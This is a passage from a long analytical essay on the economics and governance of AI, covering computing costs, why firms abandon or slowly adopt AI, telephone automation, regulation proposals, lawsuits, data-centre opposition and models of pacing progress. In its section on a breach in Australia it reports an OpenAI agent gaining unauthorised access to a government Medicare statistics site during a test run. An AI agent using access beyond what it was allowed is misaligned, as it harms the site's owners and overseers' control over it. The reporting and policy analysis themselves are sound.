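A new model also competes with last year's model. If last year's model now costs 38 cents for a task and the new one costs $5, the new one has to save nearly five minutes of review, at $60 an hour, to be worth buying. Kan and colleagues observe that it won't save that much on many routine tasks. Cost is therefore much more likely to limit the use of the newest frontier models than the use of AI in general.

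Fast price falls also make it harder for the companies that train models to recover their costs. Suppose a new model brings in $1 billion in its first three months, and competition then cuts the price of that level of performance by 66 per cent a quarter. If usage stays the same, all later sales add up to only a little over $500 million. The developer's share of the benefit, s in the builder's rule, shrinks very quickly. A developer has to recover the cost of training within a few months, find many more customers, or train a better model that can again sell at a high price. Those that can afford it have so far kept training better models.

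### Shortages of chips and power

A shortage of chips or electricity would raise the price of computing. In the example with a quarter-hour of review, the price would have to rise more than ninefold, from $5 to over $45, before the firm went back to paying a person. A smaller increase would be enough to stop long jobs that use a lot of computing to produce something of modest value.

Most of the fall in AI prices seems to come from better models and software rather than cheaper computing. Roodman and Bye found that AI's price fell six times as fast as the price of computing. If they were comparing compound rates, computing got only about 1.5 times cheaper each year, while better models and software alone made AI about eight times cheaper each year. AI's price would probably fall more slowly than that if chips stopped improving, because researchers also need a lot of chips to develop better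 models and software.

In one of Esposito and Zhang's simulations, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient and starting a business gets easier. After 15 years, people consume 8.0 per cent more than before if suppliers can easily add computing capacity, and 5.7 per cent more if they can't. Scarce computing therefore reduces the benefit by less than a third in their model.

Technology companies have so far responded to power shortages by paying more for power rather than using less. They have signed contracts to reopen closed nuclear plants and ordered gas turbines from a company that wants to build supersonic airliners. They evidently expect computing to remain valuable at higher electricity prices, but they may not be able to build power stations quickly enough for the largest training runs they want.

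### If investors lost patience

AI prices might also be low because investors are paying part of the bill, as governments did for Concorde. Anthropic's accounts, which became public in October 2026, do not look like Concorde's. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss came from revaluing notes held by investors after the company's shares rose in value. In the first half of the year, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out.

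Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in those six months, and its customers paid about 1.8 times that. Even if the whole sum went on serving customers, there is little sign that Anthropic as a whole was selling its models for less than they cost to run. Some products or customers could still be unprofitable, and other AI companies may be in a weaker position.

The risk lies in Anthropic's spending commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz puts those for computing alone at roughly $800 billion. These sums equal about 14 and 25 years of sales at the revenue of early 2026. The company also had $131 billion in hand, but it can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing very fast. Mowshowitz notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter, though probably temporarily.

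If growth stopped, investors would probably refuse to fund the next and much larger training runs, so cost could delay more capable models. It would do much less to stop people from using existing ones. Most Concorde routes did not earn enough to cover the fuel and maintenance that British Airways and Air France had to keep paying for, whereas a trained model can earn more than it costs to run. Its owner, or whoever bought it from a bankrupt owner, would have every reason to keep selling access. The data centres would also remain, and their new owners might rent out the chips for whatever they could get, which would make AI cheaper to use.

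## Why are AI systems abandoned or slow to be adopted?

Organisations sometimes give up AI systems that would cost very little to run, and many firms that could use AI hardly use it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) investigates why organisations decide against building an AI system, or stop building or using one. It collects possible reasons from about 160 academic papers, industry reports, news articles and similar sources, and sorts the reasons into six groups.

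To find real cases, they searched the AIAAIC repository, a public database of controversies about AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension", "withdrawal" and "scrapped" in its notes on how each organisation had responded, and found 143 entries. They excluded 52 because the case did not involve an AI system, or because the organisation had only changed its system or later brought it back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85 per cent), the organisation had deployed the system before abandoning it.

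Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or manage AI. The 28 who qualified described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned but weren't.

| Reason | Examples | Public cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, staff or campaigners | 45–48 | 8 |
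| Legal concerns | Data protection rules, liability | 37–38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Poor data, a model that performs badly | 23–26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | New priorities, lack of support from managers | 3–10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | Too little money, computing or expertise | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several reasons. The ranges reflect two different counts in the paper. Only the first group looks like restraint, and even there a company may respond to ethical complaints because ignoring them would be expensive.

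### What a database of controversies leaves out

Ethical concerns played a part in 89 per cent of the public cases but only 18 per cent of those in the survey. Resource constraints played a part in 4 per cent of the public cases and 53 per cent of those in the survey. Much of the difference probably comes from how cases get into the database, since journalists are more likely to report on a hiring tool that discriminates against women than on a sales forecast that never worked.

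Suppose, with invented figures, that organisations abandon 100 AI systems for ethical reasons and 900 for technical or financial ones. If the database records 60 per cent of the ethical cases but only 2 per cent of the others, it will contain 60 ethical cases and 18 others. Ethical reasons will then account for 77 per cent of the abandonments in the database, but only 10 per cent of all abandonments.

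The survey is too small to give the true proportions, but it includes failures that the public never heard about. One team gave up a system for identifying vessels with high-risk labour practices, partly because it had no complete record of which vessels had used them. Three other respondents said paying an outside supplier had turned out to be cheaper or easier. Abandoning an in-house system can therefore bring more business to companies that sell general-purpose AI.

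The reasons organisations give in public may also be incomplete. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, an early language model it had developed, a spokesperson cited the cost of running it. Critics also complained about misinformation, and both may have contributed to the decision.

The 91 cases make up only 4 per cent of the database. The keyword search may have missed some, but most AI systems seem to stay in use after a controversy. HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest.

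### Three retreats in 2025

In January 2025 Meta deleted a group of AI-run Instagram and Facebook profiles that it had created in 2023. Users had just rediscovered the profiles and were mocking them, and one, presented as a Black mother, had told a journalist that none of its creators were Black. Meta said it was fixing a bug that stopped people from blocking the profiles, but it acted within days of the criticism, so embarrassment was probably at least as important.

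The same month, Apple suspended AI-written summaries of news alerts on the iPhone. The BBC had complained about a summary that appeared under the BBC's name and falsely stated that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple said it was working on improvements, and the feature's failure seems enough to explain the suspension. Apple brought the summaries back later that year with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

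Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting human agents again but kept the assistant.

### The telephone operator

A company can also want a technology but take decades to install it everywhere. In the first telephone exchanges, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch to do this job. He offered it to the Bell System, the group of companies that AT&T later headed, but got no reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Bell's managers thought human operators were more flexible and gave better service.

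AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of its system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on an island off California, did not close until June 1978 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

AT&T was slow to automate switching at first partly because its tests in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment was no cheaper or better than operators. But switching was also connected to almost everything else the company did. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and dealt with emergencies. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges, teach customers to dial and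 ask regulators to approve new prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might keep people in a job that a machine could do more cheaply. Each activity in the business, such as billing, combines a task of its own with switching. The activity costs

1 − (a ÷ 2) × k − m

where k is the number of those two tasks that a machine does (0, 1 or 2), a is the saving when machines do both, and m is an extra saving from using the same method for both tasks, whether that is people or machines. Suppose a is 0.20 and m is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 if people do both tasks and 0.65 if machines do both, but 0.90 if a machine takes over only the switching. Automating only the switching therefore loses money, and automating everything takes a large investment.

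These connections help explain why AT&T started so late. The size of local markets better explains why it then took almost 60 years to finish. A network of n telephones has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs to connect, or 4,950 for 100 telephones and more than a billion for 45,000. Operators struggled with this complexity in cities but managed easily in small towns, so machines saved much less there. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500.

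AT&T was also a monopoly for most of this period, and a competitor might have forced it to move faster, though Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it. Regulators let the company charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to buy machines. Britain and Australia also took about as long, but state monopolies ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison cannot show what competition would have done. Some small independent American companies adopted Strowger's switches before AT&T, mainly in rural places where it was hard to staff an exchange all night.

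### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each stage can move only so fast, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

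Safety is one reason AI systems are adopted slowly. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting patients whose sepsis a doctor had already noticed. Such mistakes are hard to find in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is a major reason why people who make important decisions about individuals still mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old, for example to estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for a similar reason. Their mistakes can kill people, so they can't learn by trial and error as freely as a chess program that plays itself for a few hours.

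The other limit is how fast organisations can change. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more autonomy. The benefits did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is beginning to follow the same pattern. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

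*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the normal-technology argument would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many of the limits lie outside the systems. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the argument's measures of adoption and objects that a slow change can still be unlike any that earlier technologies brought.

### How many firms use AI?

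The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. On that measure, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50.

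Other estimates are much higher because they count different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The payments company Ramp produces one such estimate, 55.9 per cent, from the transactions of businesses in its own sample (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Employees may also use AI without their employer reporting it. Last winter, firms with 32 per cent of American jobs said they used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), but Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) estimates that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

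Most of this use was still shallow in early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report from the Census data that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in only one to three business functions.

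So far, these figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that using AI is very different from reorganising around it. They give weaker support to the prediction that change will take decades. In April, firms' answers implied that about 22 per cent would be using AI by the autumn, and the actual figure was higher. If the share keeps growing by about 8 percentage points a year, half of American firms will be using AI by the end of 2029, seven years after the release of ChatGPT. AT&T took about 17 years after introducing its first dial telephones to convert half of its system to dial. The comparison favours AI, because a firm counts as a user if it has used a chatbot once in two weeks, whereas a dial telephone replaced an operator on every local call.

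### More code, but few more releases

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so their experience can show some of what happens after the first stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

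Tools that suggest the next lines of code increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, brought the increase to 140 per cent when they worked alongside the developer and 180 per cent when they also worked alone. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more finished versions that people can install. In four large app stores, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

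Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

(½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

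where c is the amount of code and h is the amount of human work on it, both starting at 1. If c rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. But if AI also makes the human stage 50 per cent more productive, the limit rises to 89 per cent.

The true effect on software could be larger than 30 per cent, because one release may contain much more than another and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use. It could also be smaller if quality fell, which Demirer and colleagues could measure only indirectly.

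*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose head of technology told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output as code changes completed per developer and did not limit their spending on AI. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept growing with experience. But the company did not approach its target until the tenth month, and output hardly rose in its older code.

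Each reviewer had twice as many changes to handle. The company coped by having software check more of the code, while human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is encouraging, but some flaws may take longer to appear.

### Can general-purpose AI get round these obstacles?

When Westland gave up the Rotodyne, nobody else was building one. But a company that withdraws an AI product can try the same model on a different task the next week, or a better model on the same task a few months later. Meta, Apple and Klarna all continued to use AI after pulling back. The number of abandoned products is therefore weak evidence of whether people will abandon the technology.

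A capable agent might also remove much of the integration work. AT&T needed dials, new directories and trained customers because its machines could not interpret a spoken request for a number. A machine that could do so could have replaced the operator and left the rest of the business almost unchanged. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, AT&T would have kept m even if it had automated only the switching. The cost in the example would then have fallen immediately from 0.85 to 0.75, instead of rising to 0.90.

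Today's agents can already read emails, operate software designed for people and write the code that connects one program to another. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-generated code overloaded the reviewers, and automated review then took over part of their job. AI could relieve other bottlenecks in the same way. But even this company, which was keen on AI and had plenty of money for it, needed ten months. Appel and colleagues warn that some firms may first have to spend heavily on modernising their data.

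Responsibility is harder to automate. A hospital has to answer to patients and regulators for its mistakes, so it may require a doctor's approval even if an AI system is usually right. The delay this causes depends on how carefully people check the system's work. If they approve nearly everything without comment, as many of the code reviewers did, a person is still formally responsible but adds little delay.

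Buyers also usually take time to trust a system, since they need evidence of how it performs in their own business. Some don't wait for that evidence. One respondent in Chappidi and Singh's survey had warned a client that a system for extracting information from leases might produce made-up details, but the client wanted a product with AI in it and went ahead. Buyers under pressure to adopt AI can therefore start using it before it is reliable, which may lead to more withdrawals later.

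Physical work is the clearest limit on AI adoption. Bonney and colleagues found that 52 per cent of firms using AI apply it to sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common uses. An agent can reorganise a warehouse's records overnight, but moving the pallets takes people or robots. Unlike a trained model, a robot has to be manufactured, delivered and maintained for each site.

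## Could harm, law and public opposition hold back advanced AI?

AT&T took almost sixty years to replace its telephone operators even though nobody was trying to stop it, but stopping a technology altogether usually takes opponents. Successful opponents were helped by a scandal or accident that alarmed the public, disapproval from scientists, a regulator that could refuse permission, the technology's need for a large, visible facility, or a substitute that made the technology easier to do without. Opponents of SCoPEx also stopped sunlight reflection before it had an industry. Opponents of AI came too late to do that, but they have some of the other advantages.

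### A breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines in a test run, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached anyone's personal details. The company did not tell the government until September.

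The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November he announced a new AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that its standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep their models secure during both development and deployment, and quickly report behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

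The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, and the reviewers suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit this offence if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

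Australia responded quickly to an incident that hurt nobody, whereas Congress took two years to legislate after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study. But the Australian rules are still only plans. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the new laws are expected to start in 2027. They would set conditions for using AI in Australia but wouldn't stop anybody from training a model in California.

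The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, yet it made reactors more expensive, including half-built ones. An AI company can correct a fault once and update every copy of the model it runs, so a comparable accident may cost AI companies much less than it cost the nuclear industry.

### A letter from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. IFP later put the number at more than 1,300.

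The signatories warned that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not promise to slow down themselves, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

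The norm against editing embryos is much more demanding. A biologist who breaks it can expect contempt from colleagues, whereas an AI researcher can sign the statement and keep training stronger models. The signatories' position is consistent, since someone who thinks slowing down works only if everyone does it has little reason to go first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted more, and wrote that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

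Allen (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. The report is based on more than two dozen sources, who may be more worried than their colleagues.

If researchers like these refused to work, their employers would struggle to replace them. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who already challenge executives and shape policy at OpenAI and other companies. But they would lose much of this power if AI could do their research, so a professional norm would have to take hold before the event that the signatories fear.

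### Who could say no?

An ethics board can refuse a vaccine trial before anyone has been infected, but American law gives no agency the same power over the training of a frontier model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each model's capabilities and risks. A company that has published them can go ahead. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market, but that would not stop anyone from training it elsewhere.

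Amodei wants governments to be able to refuse. In September 2026 he called for slower progress, and on 30 November he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes stopping or pausing AI, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the proposals. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would prevent a much stronger model from immediately helping to build its successor, and another rule would moderate the industry's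 pace of progress.

The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days (an invented figure) and uses each one to build the next. If work on the next model stopped completely during a 90-day wait, the cycle would take 210 days and progress would slow by 43 per cent. The effect would be smaller in practice because the company could keep working with its older models. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, which on the same assumptions slows progress by at most 10 per cent.

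Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. This looks like restraint because the company is postponing a product it could sell, although better security also protects Anthropic against theft of its model.

### The objection of regulatory capture

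Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the companies may just want to keep out new competitors. Critics who favour regulation have a similar worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

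Fixed costs make the objection plausible. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would spend about 0.15 per cent of its annual revenue on them. A company that takes in $100 million a year would spend half. Rules that applied only to frontier models would do less damage, because small companies can rarely afford to train one.

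Each proposal would also affect the leading company differently. A waiting period would hurt the company with the strongest model most, because it would have to leave that model idle while rivals catch up. A limit on the pace of the whole industry could preserve the leader's position for years. So a proposal's details matter more than who proposed it. DuPont supported a ban on CFCs when it hoped to profit from the replacements, and the ban still protected the ozone layer.

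It is also unclear how hard the companies would push for strict rules. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But AI companies have also lobbied against regulation.

Congress has not yet acted. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes political resistance to the September appeals, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reception for the November ones. Sacks told CBS News that safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever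 they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can act without waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. The groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

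An order like that would be a real refusal, but it would be hard to win. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must normally show that they have already lost money or property, and most of the harm these plaintiffs fear has not happened yet. And if a judge treats executives' warnings as evidence against them, other executives will have a reason to stop giving warnings.

Liability for harm already done is more familiar to courts, and adds to L, the builder's expected loss. It works badly for disasters, however, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. For a single possible disaster,

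L = q × min(D, A)

where q is the chance of the disaster, D is the damage and A is what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. Even a perfect court would leave it with far too little reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would inspect the company and charge more for a riskier model. But in late 2025 several American insurers sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions could discourage cautious firms from using AI.

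The nuclear industry had the same problem, and governments solved it by taking on much of the risk. In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total, and companies went on to build reactors. A government that wants AI enough could take on much of its risk in the same way.

### Data centres and their neighbours

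Data centres are the easiest part of the AI industry for opponents to find. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, including $18 billion blocked outright. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months.

These are large sums even for this industry. The four biggest American technology companies invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in AI. But a blocked project's value covers several years of planned spending, and a delayed project may still go ahead.

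A developer refused in one place can move the project to another. Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, and the developer carried on with a redesigned version outside the city. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many of them went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, but companies could still build in the next county.

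Most neighbours of data centres object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. A developer can meet these objections with quieter fans, recycled water and its own power station, without changing the AI. But opposition to data centres and opposition to AI itself can reinforce each other. The Straits Times reports that the Medicare breach has led to more scrutiny of data-centre approvals in Australia.

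Opinion polls suggest that opponents have many potential allies. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 50 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. Both surveys came before the Medicare breach and the companies' warnings of 2026.

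People who favour AI rules in a survey may still base their vote on something else, such as food prices. But Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters in the November elections showed they were "unhappy about AI", and that Democrats appear to be taking this seriously. Public fear of nuclear reactors had its greatest effect when voters faced a direct choice, as in Italy's referendums, and no country has yet held a referendum on AI.

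### Are chips like reactors?

Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. The largest data centres use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so they need transmission lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. A handful of factories make nearly all of the best chips. A government that wanted to limit training would therefore have only a few places to watch.

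The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Once trained, a model can run on a few chips. It is also easy to move, unlike a reactor, because the parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

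*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines developments that could leave governments unable to limit AI, even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. The controls he has in mind would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that lets people train dangerous models with less computing. Countries would inspect each other, and people could keep using existing models that are not dangerous.

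| Development | Effect | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places nobody monitors | Secret training becomes possible | With difficulty |
| Companies learn to train across many small sites | Each site can stay below the limit | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms need less computing | The limit has to keep falling | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
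| AI companies gain political influence | Governments hesitate to act | Yes |
| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals cannot trust each other | Yes |

Improving algorithms may be the hardest problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, training it in the same time would take about 400 chips after five years at the slowest rate, or about 28 after two years at the fastest.

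That is why Barnett would restrict research as well as chips, perhaps by regularly interviewing leading researchers. Nuclear regulators never needed to restrict physicists' research on cheaper reactors. Barnett notes that relatively few people can currently advance the frontier of AI, which would help, but interviews would become much less useful if AI could do the research.

Barnett recommends cheaper steps for now, such as recording where chips are, building location trackers into new ones and keeping chip factories few. These would preserve the option of a limit without imposing one. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he advises governments to act early. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify acting at almost any date. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad, because it includes any model that could substantially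 help to develop a harmful one. Some people will think companies have already trained such a model.

### When one system is enough

Even if a campaign against advanced AI were as successful as the one against nuclear power, it might achieve too little. Italy and later Germany closed their reactors, while France kept its own. An opponent of nuclear power could still count these closures as progress, because half as many reactors produce about half as much waste. Korzekwa warns that AI may be different, since a single powerful system could endanger the whole world.

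Suppose that ten companies each independently have a 10 per cent chance of building a system that causes a global disaster. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰

or 65 per cent. If opponents stop eight of the ten, it falls to 19 per cent. That is a great improvement, but nobody would consider it safe. Countries that had banned AI would also suffer the disaster along with everyone else, so they would have gained much less from their ban than Italians gained from theirs.

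If harm instead grows with the number of systems in use, as with fraud or lost jobs, partial success in limiting AI is much more useful. National laws and local refusals can then do a lot of good without a worldwide agreement. Whether rival companies and governments could reach one is a separate problem.

### The economic case for going slowly

A government can have reason to delay a technology even if it thinks disaster is unlikely. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that speeds up growth in many industries but might be dangerous. They assume that people learn over time whether it is dangerous, that wider use would make any damage worse, and that some industries cannot stop using it once the danger becomes clear.

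On these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and then usually accelerate. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 30 per cent chance of revealing itself each year. After n quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.2 × 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

This is 11 per cent after two years and 4 per cent after five, so society can justify using the technology more. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because there is more to lose from spreading it widely before discovering the danger. Companies that pay for only part of the damage will adopt it too quickly.

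The benefit of waiting depends on how much people learn and whether they could undo a mistake. Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, using it is worth 10 a year for the next ten years. If it is dangerous, using it causes a permanent loss of 300. The table shows the expected value of using it now and of waiting a year, assuming people abandon it if they learn it is dangerous.

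| Chance that a year's wait exposes a dangerous technology | Use it now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 42 |
| 100% | 20 | 72 |

Waiting is better if it has more than about a 13 per cent chance of exposing the danger. But if people could undo the mistake and limit the loss to 30, using the technology now would be worth 74, and waiting would not be worthwhile even if it revealed everything.

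Years without harm are less reassuring if the danger appears only in stronger models. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore allows for two kinds of learning. People can learn by scaling a technology up, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. What they learn one way can also change how they interpret what they learn the other way, as when a side effect of early use takes years to appear.

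Their solution is a limit on how quickly the company may expand the technology. The regulator sets it at the pace it would choose if it were in charge, using only what it knows. The company may go slower. The limit on further expansion falls after bad news and rises after good news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator is unsure what the company knows or wants. They assume that the technology is either good or bad for society, that nobody can reverse its expansion, and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator. They also assume that the company is more willing than society to take risks, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If such a company expands more slowly than the limit allows, it must have a good reason, and its caution benefits society too.

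This speed limit is also credible, because it is always what the regulator would choose with the evidence it has. By contrast, a regulator that threatens a huge future tax might later prefer not to collect it. The case for a limit gets stronger if researchers can use the extra time to make the technology safer.

A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days is a crude version of this policy. OpenAI's proposal to prove that safeguards work before each threshold is closer to it, since progress would depend on evidence. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model assumes a single company and a regulator who can measure what it does and enforce the limit. If chips and algorithms spread as Barnett fears, neither assumption will hold.

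### What delay would cost

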